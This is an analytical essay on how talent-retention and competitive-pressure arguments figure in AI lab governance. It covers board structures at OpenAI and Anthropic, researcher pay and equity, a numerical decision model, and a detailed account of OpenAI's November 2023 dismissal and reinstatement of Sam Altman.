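# Talent Retention and Competitive Pressure as Arguments in the Governance of AI Labs

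## Who governs an AI lab and why its staff can leave

Leaders, boards and investors of AI companies cite talent retention and competitive pressure when they resist decisions about how to govern those companies. The *retention argument* is that a lab should not take a governance decision because essential staff would leave. The *competitive-pressure argument* is that a lab should not restrict itself or slow down because rivals would gain ground, whether or not any staff leave. A lab here means a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are the best known, and Meta and xAI compete with them.

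The retention argument drew wide attention in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Similar arguments have since appeared in disputes over ownership, employment contracts and promises about safety. How much weight such an argument deserves depends partly on who has the authority to make a decision at a lab and partly on how easily staff who dislike it can leave.

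### What a board may do

A board of directors is a small group that oversees a company's managers without running the business day to day. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. It approves large changes, such as a merger or a new legal form. It also oversees risks, which at an AI lab include the risk that a model is dangerous. In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who owe them duties of care and loyalty.

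AI labs have borrowed from two less common legal forms, the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and as a rule only a director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce them, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. A public benefit corporation has shareholders and seeks profit, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Courts rarely second-guess how directors strike that balance, so the form allows a board to put safety ahead of profit but does very little to make it do so.

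### Who has the last word

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019. A restructuring in October 2025 renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation and made the business a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. This is a form of *nonprofit control*, in which a charity's board has final authority over a profit-making AI company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, though it owned only 26% of the shares at the restructuring. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

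Accounts differ on whether the Foundation alone can remove directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general announced the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint and remove them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of OpenAI's original plan, reads the final terms as giving the Foundation the sole right to appoint directors but a non-exclusive right to remove them.

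The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the chief executive or a delegate routinely decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal advisory group assesses its risks. Most Foundation directors also sit on the Group's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not, and neither does Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the Group's meetings as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

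Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that listed its shares in November 2026, splits authority between a trust and its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

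Unusually, Anthropic's employees also get a say, through a class of stock that has no economic value but lets them vote on a few matters. One is the choice of a "designated" director among the trust's four. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on TechCrunch, explains that if the trust names that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the question to an employee vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It is less clear who would stop a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a decision.

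Google DeepMind has no comparable body above it. It is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its head answers to Alphabet's management. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of the shareholder votes through dual-class stock, in which some shares carry far more votes than others. This lets founders raise money from outside investors without giving up control. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Directors of a founder-controlled company can vote to dismiss the founder, but the founder can then vote to replace them, so the attempt would fail even without a staff revolt.

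### Why researchers can move

Most employment in the United States is at will, meaning that either side may end it at any time without giving a reason. Employers in many states restrict where employees can go next with a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a rival for some period after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has since 1872 voided these clauses and any other contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the rule has expressly covered clauses that employees signed in other states. But English courts will enforce a non-compete of reasonable length, so Google DeepMind's staff in London may be bound by one.

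A departing researcher is still not allowed to take trade secrets such as code or confidential documents. But the researcher will remember much of what a rival wants to know, including what researchers call a model's "recipe": its size, its mix of data, how it was trained, and the tricks the team learned from failed runs.

Staff can move between labs very quickly. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, announced her resignation on 27 July 2026, citing exhaustion. Within 48 hours there were reports that she had joined OpenAI to lead a research programme, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

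Few people have the rarest skills because they can be learned only at the few organisations that own enough computing power. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese market, a headhunter estimated that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. A recruiter at ByteDance recalled a 2024 target list of a few hundred core researchers. Both figures are guesses from people in the trade, and headhunters profit from scarcity, but they are at least of the same order of magnitude.

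The wider research workforce turns over fast. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) cites figures from the data provider People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The same data put the median tenure of an Anthropic researcher at 0.8 years, but this probably reflects rapid hiring rather than mass departures, because Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%. If a workforce grows to two and a half times its size within a year, at least three in five of its members joined that year, and the median tenure falls below a year even if nobody resigns.

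Pay rose steeply in the summer of 2025, when Meta set out to staff a new laboratory. Its offers could exceed $100 million for the first year and reach $300 million over four years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which took the larger figure from WIRED. Fortune (2025) put the package of Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, above $200 million. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed such reports, saying that others had "misrepresented" the company's packages.

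Reports from 2026 do not show pay falling back. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) said the previous year's contest had driven packages into the hundreds of millions "for the most elite". Estimates for everyone else are much lower. In August, *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) put average stock pay at OpenAI at about $1.5 million, and the annual pay of senior researchers at Google DeepMind mostly between $500,000 and $2 million. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, had given a range of $3 million to $7 million for senior research scientists in 2025. These estimates are hard to reconcile because they cover different groups and count different things. An established researcher at a leading lab probably earns between the high hundreds of thousands and several million dollars a year, and nine-figure packages go to a very small number of people.

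宁 argues that pay is so high because a buyer bids according to what it would lose if a competitor hired the person instead. Training a leading model can cost more than $100 million. A run that crashes and has to restart can cost tens of millions of yuan within days, sometimes more than 100 million (roughly $14 million), in electricity and wear on hardware, so a salary of a few million yuan is cheap for somebody who prevents one such failure. On this account, the premium goes to people who can relieve the current bottleneck, and will shift to others when the bottleneck changes. It also depends on the buyers' cash, which they are spending quickly on data centres.

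An *outside option* is the best alternative a person has if they leave, such as a rival's job offer or the chance to found a company. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to start a firm called Discovery Loop with three senior researchers, who left with him. According to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026), Google tried to keep them, failed, and then planned to invest in the firm. Lin Junyang, who had led Alibaba's Qwen models, raised money at a $2 billion valuation after resigning, before his company had a product or a public name.

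### Shares, vesting and tender offers

Labs pay a large part of these sums in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to acquire them. Equity usually *vests*, which means employees earn it in instalments, typically over four years, and forfeit the unvested part if they leave. A private company's shares have no daily market price. Their paper value is based on what investors paid in the latest funding round, and staff can turn that value into money only when somebody offers to buy. A *tender offer* is an arranged sale in which staff sell shares to investors at a set price.

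Suppose a lab has one billion shares and investors value it at $100 billion, so that each share is worth $100. The lab grants a researcher 40,000 shares, which vest evenly over four years. After two years she owns 20,000 shares and has another 20,000 to come. Her position then depends on the valuation of the company:

| Valuation of the lab | Price per share | Vested shares | Unvested shares |
|---|---|---|---|
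| $50 billion | $50 | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 billion | $100 | $2 million | $2 million |
| $200 billion | $200 | $4 million | $4 million |

Now the lab arranges a tender offer at $100 a share and lets each employee sell a quarter of their vested shares. She can sell 5,000 and receive $500,000 before tax. If the board scares off the buyers, she receives nothing for now. If the next investors value the lab at $50 billion, she is $2 million poorer on paper, though her salary has not changed. OpenAI's staff were waiting for a tender offer at a valuation of $86 billion when the board dismissed Altman.

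Vesting also gives her a reason to stay, since she would lose $2 million in unvested shares if she left today. A rich enough rival can cover that loss. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers in 2025 included compensation for equity that recruits gave up by leaving their employers.

The amounts at stake are much larger than in 2023. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Now that the company is public, its staff can sell their shares on the stock exchange, subject to the waiting periods that usually follow a listing. OpenAI was still private in late October and was expected to list in 2027, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Until it lists, its staff depend on tender offers and similar private sales.

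*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for designing structures to shield directors from shareholders who want profit, then giving large stakes in future profit to employees and to suppliers of capital and computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and argues that their pressure will pull the labs towards profit despite the shields. It predates the current structures of both companies, but both labs still pay staff in equity. The argument cannot establish motive, because a researcher with $4 million in shares may oppose a board's decision either for the money or because she thinks the decision is wrong.

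### Exit and voice

The usual terms for how people respond when an organisation disappoints them come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). *Exit* means leaving, and *voice* means staying and pressing for change. A customer exits by switching brands and an employee by resigning, while voice ranges from a private complaint to open revolt. Hirschman thought that managers listen more carefully to people who could leave, but that when leaving is very easy, those who care most about the organisation's failings may go first, and those who remain complain less. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work.

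In an AI lab, exit means resigning to join a rival, found a company or leave the field. Voice includes objections in internal meetings, letters to the board, public criticism and, at Anthropic, the employee vote. Curi gives recent examples of each. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. At OpenAI, some researchers openly criticised a pro-AI political group, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Voice is risky because at-will employment, which lets staff quit freely, also lets the company fire them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent.

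A threat to resign combines voice and exit, since the objection has force because the person making it might leave. It works only if it is a *credible threat*, meaning that those who make it would find it worth carrying out if they were ignored. A researcher with a matching offer from Meta can make such a threat alone, but a colleague who has no other offer and whose wealth is mostly in unvested shares may be bluffing when they sign a letter threatening to resign.

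## The retention argument, premise by premise

In the days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the company's executives put the retention argument to the directors plainly. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, described the meeting in a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025. He was testifying in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever said the executives told the board that if Altman did not return, "OpenAI will be destroyed", and that this would be inconsistent with the company's mission (transcript, p. 304). Helen Toner, a director who worked at a Georgetown University think tank, replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she had said so "even more directly than that". When a lawyer asked for his own view,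 he said he could imagine extreme hypothetical circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

Toner had given her side in December 2023, in a Wall Street Journal interview reprinted by Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. A lawyer for OpenAI had told the directors that they would breach their legal duties if they stayed on and the company fell apart. With executives in the room, Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission". She said she took the lawyer's warning as intimidation. She had meant that the mission does not, by definition, require OpenAI to go on existing. She was not proposing to let it collapse, and she added that the directors "all worked very hard" to keep the company going.

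The executives' short statement depends on four premises, which apply equally to other decisions a board might take:

1. The decision would make many staff leave.
2. Those staff would strengthen a rival.
3. The lab could not replace them.
4. The loss would harm the lab's mission more than the decision would help it.

If all four premises hold, the board should not take the decision. The claim "OpenAI will be destroyed" combines the first and third premises. The second was implicit, because Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff. The claim about the mission is only half of premise 4, which also requires weighing the harm against whatever the directors hoped to gain by dismissing Altman. A director could therefore have believed every prediction the executives made and still disagreed with them about what to do.

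### Whether staff would leave, and for whom

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that some threats to resign are bluffs, which a board should discount. In November 2023, however, the directors underestimated the risk that staff would leave. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that the staff's apparent willingness to go had surprised the directors.

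A more serious objection is that the number of people who would leave depends on what each employee expects the others to do. Sutskever had told the independent directors that he thought dismissing Altman was appropriate, but within days of the dismissal he signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return. According to Fortune (2026), he told the jury at the trial of Musk's case in May 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Observer reports that he called the reversal a "Hail Mary". He also had a large financial interest, though he said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his shares that weekend.

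Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave the jury a similar reason for signing. She understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate", according to a news report reposted by Sarkari Forms. Neither signed out of loyalty to Altman, but each signature made a mass departure look more likely to the next person who had to choose. People who would otherwise stay have good reason to leave a lab that is losing its staff, so Premise 1 can come true partly because people believe it.

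Whoever shapes the staff's expectations therefore also affects whether the premise is true. Toner later complained that employees had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return with full control or the destruction of OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, a commentary on an interview she gave. Tasha McCauley, another director who voted for the dismissal, testified that the board heard reports of Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, telephoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported her testimony from the trial. If what the board heard was accurate, Altman was helping to cause the departures that others then cited as a reason to reinstate him. By explaining so little, the directors had also let others shape the staff's expectations. The danger was still real, but the board could have changed the odds of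 departures as well as estimated them.

Premise 2 concerns where people go. Not everyone who resigns joins a rival, and those who do may scatter among several. Microsoft made the premise far more plausible in November 2023 by offering to take everyone at once, which would have kept working teams together. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that "a bunch of people leaving" had turned into talk of a new company, and that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology" (Field and Lopatto, 2026). One critic quoted by Fortune (2023) said the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter".

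Microsoft was an unusual rival because it was also OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power. If OpenAI's staff moved there, the most important consequence for the mission would be that the same people would do similar work without a nonprofit board above them. Campbell told the jury she feared that the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety. If they had been about to join a lab she considered more careful, the second premise would have been just as true, but it would have been a much weaker argument against the dismissal, or even an argument for it. Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI. To someone who thinks Anthropic is the more careful company, their departure strengthened a rival but also served OpenAI's professed mission.

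The objection to premise 3 is that almost everyone can be replaced eventually, since a lab can promote deputies and recruit from competitors. But the lab also has to consider how long it would take to recover and what would happen in the meantime. Sixty researchers who resign over a year can each hand over their work to a successor, but if all sixty resign in one week, the people who would have taught the newcomers are gone too. The threat in 2023 was of a sudden mass resignation, which a board cannot judge from normal researcher turnover.

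When staff leave, a lab also keeps assets such as its trained models, code, data and customers. It can rebuild around these to the extent that its technology is in files and machines rather than in people's knowledge. OpenAI was unusual here too, because its machines belonged to Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes Altman as once saying that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. The executives' forecast that OpenAI would be destroyed therefore depended on Microsoft as well as on staff, so the case is weak evidence that departures alone can destroy a lab.

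One commentary, *OpenAI leaks confirm the story*, suggests the board could have replied that the company was "perfectly capable of carrying on without Altman" under its existing executives. That would have been a good answer to premise 3 if the executives had agreed, but they were telling the board the opposite. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the board had made interim chief executive, said in her deposition that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

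### What the mission requires

Premise 4 needs little defence in an ordinary company, because a lab that loses its researchers loses much of what its shareholders own. Fortune pointed out during the crisis that a board with duties to shareholders would not normally risk such an exodus, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit board could. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. This part of his testimony is close to a textbook statement of the law. For a nonprofit board, the collapse of the company is a wrong only if it damages the mission. The lawyer who told Toner that she had to resign assumed that a collapse would damage it.

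OpenAI set out that purpose in its 2018 Charter, which states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI says it will try to build such systems itself, but will also regard the mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve the same result. Unusually for a company, it also commits "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

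OpenAI said it made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It later cited the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, along with its cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

This is enough to establish Toner's general point. An organisation that has promised to give up the race in certain conditions cannot also hold that its place in the race is the mission. The executives could have replied by citing the Charter, which says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be sufficient. A company that had just lost most of its researchers would not be on the cutting edge. But the Charter says OpenAI needs to lead so that it can be effective in addressing AGI's impact on society.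 Here too, leadership is a means to an end, and OpenAI could give it up if it stopped serving that end.

Whether OpenAI's collapse in November 2023 would have served the mission is a separate question, on which the clause gives Toner little support. It applies only when another project is close to AGI, ahead of OpenAI, aligned in its values, and careful. Microsoft was building its AI products on OpenAI's models, so it was hardly ahead. The clause also requires OpenAI to assist the other project, which it can do only if it still has researchers and can direct them. Winding down a lab and transferring its people and models in an orderly way is very different from losing the staff to a walkout. Sutskever's answer, that collapse might be right in some extreme case but was wrong in this one, fits the Charter better than the executives' flat statement and is compatible with what Toner later said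 she had meant.

The directors did consider something closer to what the clause describes. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the dismissal he heard of a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, though the only reason he gave was that he did not want it, and he recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner testified that she had thought the merger worth considering "among our set of difficult options", as Field and Lopatto reported. A merger, like a walkout to Microsoft, would have ended OpenAI as an independent company, but its effect on the mission might have been quite different, so whether the lab survives cannot settle premise 4.

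The clause also raises a problem for the view that a board should always give way to the threat of collapse. Suppose the trigger had been met and the board had ordered OpenAI to stop competing. Many employees' shares would have lost value, the project they had joined would have gone to someone else, and a third lab could have offered them the chance to carry on. They could then have told the board that standing down would destroy the company, in the same words the executives used in 2023. If that is always a sufficient reason to give way, OpenAI could never have kept its promise to stop competing.

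The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* describes a court filing in which twelve former employees supported Musk's case and made a related argument. They opposed a plan, since revised, to move control from the nonprofit to the business. They wrote that under this plan OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to the clause, because shareholders would want it to race ahead and perhaps cut corners on safety. They were writing about investors, but employees who own shares have some of the same incentive.

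OpenAI has since moved away from the promise. Euronews (2026) reported in April that under its new principles the company will no longer step aside for a safety-conscious competitor. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it must be prepared to update its positions as it learns more and will be open about when and why it does so. In June, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that names five principles as the guide to its work and keeps the old wording of the mission. An executive who made the retention argument today would no longer have to explain away the stop-and-assist clause. But the mission still concerns what AGI does for humanity, and it still does not include OpenAI's survival.

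The other half of premise 4 is the good that the decision would do, and the directors had a case here that the executives left out of their statement. Toner wrote after leaving the board that the dismissal was about the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company" and was not motivated by a wish to slow OpenAI's work, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. Sutskever told the jury that an environment in which executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. If they were right about Altman, leaving him in place would also have damaged the mission, though more slowly and less visibly than a walkout. The board's difficulty was that, unlike the number of signatures on a letter, this damage could not be measured.

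### Arguments that resemble it

People often make the retention argument alongside others that sound similar. Separating them matters in practice because a response to one may not answer another.

The competitive-pressure argument is the easiest to confuse with the retention argument, since both involve rivals. Suppose a board orders a six-month delay so that testers can finish examining a model. The head of research objects that two competitors will release similar models first, and that her best people will leave for a company that ships their work. If every employee had signed a binding promise to stay, she would not have to worry about losing people, but the competitors would still release first. That part of her objection is competitive pressure. Better pay or a fuller explanation of the delay might keep her researchers, but it wouldn't stop competitors from releasing first. An agreement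 among all the labs to delay would address both worries, because competitors would also have to wait and her researchers would have no faster lab to join.

An organisation has *key-person dependence* when people think its value rests on one person or a few people. A key-person argument holds that a lab should keep someone because its value depends on that person. Altman's case is hard to classify. The executives named only him, which sounds like a key-person argument, but the destruction they predicted would have come mostly from other people following him out, and Nadella said he wanted the whole team. The key-person part is the loss OpenAI might still have suffered if every researcher had stayed, because Altman would have been absent from its dealings with investors and Microsoft. A board can reduce that loss by preparing a successor, but that does not answer the retention argument if the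 staff refuse to work for the successor.

In a Delaware case about a family company outside the AI industry, a judge accepted that the chief executive had proved himself "a good operator". The judge nonetheless held that three directors had rationally concluded that his long resistance to board oversight, his imperious manner and his refusal to compromise with his sisters threatened the company. On that reasoning, a leader's success in running the business does not prove that a board is wrong to remove him. The ruling does not cover what directors should do when staff threaten to leave too.

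The claim that staff deserve a say differs from the retention argument because it does not depend on a prediction. Under what lawyers call the stakeholder view, a board should consider not only shareholders but also other people its decisions affect, including employees, customers and the surrounding community. On this view, an employee who could never find another job has as strong a claim as one with five offers, whereas the retention argument gives the first employee no weight.

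A letter signed by most of a lab's staff can express a prediction that people will leave, a complaint about the board's conduct, or both. Murati's evidence included both. She said the company was at risk of falling apart, which is a prediction. She also said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", which would have been a fair complaint even if nobody had meant to leave. Directors can check how they are reading such a letter by asking whether they would give it the same weight if they knew that no signatory would leave. If they would, they are treating it as something like a vote, and should consider who else has a claim to be heard. Under a mission that names all of humanity, the staff of one company are a small share of the people with such a claim, and they have a financial interest because they own shares.

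### A numerical model

Invented numbers make it easier to see how these premises combine. Suppose a board is deciding whether to dismiss a leader it no longer trusts, and scores each possible outcome by its value to the mission.

| Outcome | Value to the mission |
|---|---|
| The leader stays | 60 |
| The board dismisses the leader and the staff stay | 100 |
| The board dismisses the leader and the staff leave | 10 |

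Let *p* be the chance that dismissal sets off a mass departure. The expected value of dismissal is the average of its two outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

100 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* = 100 − 90*p*

Dismissing the leader is better than keeping them when 100 − 90*p* > 60, which means *p* is below 40/90, or about 0.44.

The board first puts the chance of a mass departure at 0.2. Dismissing the leader then has an expected value of 82, compared with 60 for keeping the leader, so the board decides to go ahead. A rival then announces that it will hire any member of staff who wants to come, at the same pay. The chance of a mass departure rises to 0.6 and the expected value of dismissal falls to 46, so the board should now keep the leader. Nobody has learned anything new about the leader, whose honesty and competence are unchanged. The rival has reversed the decision by improving the staff's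 outside option, and it need not hire anyone if the board backs down.

In the model, premise 1 is the size of *p*. Premises 2 and 3 are the reasons for scoring the worst outcome as low as 10, and premise 4 is the comparison with 60. Changing one figure at a time while holding *p* at 0.6 shows how much each assumption matters.

| Assumption | Dismissal is better if *p* is below | Expected value of dismissal at *p* = 0.6 | Better choice at *p* = 0.6 |
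|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.44 | 46 | Keep the leader |
| Departing staff join a careful lab, so the worst outcome is worth 40 | 0.67 | 64 | Dismiss |
| Dismissal would help less, so the best outcome is worth 80 | 0.29 | 38 | Keep the leader |

The middle row roughly represents the disagreement between Toner and the executives. Two people can expect the same number of resignations and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what the departing staff would do next. The last row is a warning to boards that if the gain from dismissal is modest, even a fairly small chance of a walkout is enough to rule out dismissal.

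The board may learn something about the leader from a threatened walkout. Staff see more of a chief executive than directors do, and if they threaten to resign because they know an accusation is false, the board should raise its estimate of 60 as well as its estimate of *p*. But the evidence from November 2023 shows that such a threat can be a poor guide. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another. She still supported his return, out of fear for the company, not approval of how he ran it. Robertson and colleagues report her saying that the problems persisted after he returned.

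The model also treats *p* as outside the board's control, although the directors can influence it. They can explain their reasons, line up a respected successor or secure the lab's computing supply before they act. Sutskever told the jury that his colleagues had rushed the process, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice. A slower and better prepared board might have faced a lower *p* with the same staff and offer from Microsoft, though longer preparation would have raised the risk of a leak.

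Assuming that either all the staff leave or none do is another simplification. A tenth might leave, or half, and the damage need not rise in proportion. A board also has more than two choices. OpenAI's board could have commissioned an investigation before deciding, restricted the leader's powers or agreed on a date for a handover, and in 2023 the directors explored a merger. By the time the executives spoke to them, the directors could no longer quietly keep Altman. They could either maintain the dismissal or let him return while directors who had opposed him gave up their seats. The value of his return depends on who replaces those directors and whether the new board can supervise him any better, which the figure of 60 does not capture.

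The model's most important omission is probably that it treats the decision as a single event, when staff, leaders and rivals all remember how the last one ended. A board that gives way may no longer be able to threaten credibly to dismiss anyone, and a leader who knows this has less reason to be candid with the board. If that loss of authority lowers the value of keeping the leader from 60 to 40, dismissal becomes the better choice even when the chance of a mass departure is 0.6. If the board holds firm and staff walk out, the lab may find it harder to recruit afterwards, and the figure of 10 may then be too high.

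## The threat to leave: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had five days to judge how many employees would leave. In that time Altman, Microsoft and the staff all made a mass departure more likely, and the board gave in before anyone could find out how many would have left. Some employees threatened to resign before they had anywhere to go, but most signed on only after Microsoft had promised them jobs.

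### From dismissal to reinstatement

Sutskever set the dismissal in motion. Robertson and colleagues reported from the trial that Toner testified he came to her with serious concerns about Altman. She also testified that the board acted on a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty, not on any single act. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a run of departures from the board. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo of complaints, which he sent them by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

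This secrecy made the decision possible but left the board badly placed to defend it. Sutskever's memo named employees whom the directors might want to question, but he recalled no discussion with the directors about doing so.

Four directors voted to dismiss Altman: Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. They told him at about noon on Friday 17 November. They had told Murati only the night before that she would be interim chief executive. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers resigned that night.

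In an email that weekend, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. GeekWire, a technology news site, found the email while reviewing more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit.

Early on Saturday Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he forwarded Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith's lawyers had spent the day preparing a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., for "responsible artificial intelligence", and could file the papers as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman answered "kk". The directors were meanwhile discussing Altman's return and reportedly agreed in principle to resign, but no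 deal followed.

That same weekend, the board considered a merger with Anthropic, a competitor, that would have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. Toner told the other directors about the possibility on a board call, and a second call followed with Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Sutskever recalled that the Anthropic side was excited by the idea, but he did not know what practical obstacles soon ended the talks.

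Accounts differ on who started these talks, and Sutskever said he did not know. Marketing AI Institute wrote that he had named Toner as the person who suggested the merger, and that she publicly disputed this after the deposition came out. In the transcript he is more cautious, saying he had no definite memory of anyone advocating the merger. Press accounts from 2023, in which Amodei turned the board down, suggest that the directors asked first, but they do not establish whose idea it was.

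According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a summary of the trial testimony, Toner considered a merger because the entire executive team was threatening to resign. Murati, whom the board had expected to steady the company, was no longer willing to serve as interim chief executive. The executives meant to pressure the board into bringing Altman back, but their threat first pushed it towards a merger, a more drastic way of doing without him.

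On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati was by then trying to rehire them both. The board looked for someone else to run the company, and two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly declined the job. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, accepted it. Dozens of employees announced their resignations in response. That night Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

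The staff letter became public on Monday 20 November. Its signatories demanded that every director resign, that the board appoint two new independent directors to lead it, and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They then wrote more firmly that they would take this step "imminently" unless the board complied. Roughly 500 people had signed when reporters first saw the letter, and more than 700 had by the end of the day. Most later accounts put the final total between just over 700 and 745, out of about 770 employees. Sutskever also signed, and he publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

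By Tuesday the argument was about who would sit on the next board. Altman discussed names by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith, although Microsoft had no board seat and no formal say in the choice. Nadella answered "No" to one candidate, and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". It emerged at the 2026 trial that Nadella had opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had been on Amazon's board. According to GeekWire, he said that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, which the board was free to ignore.

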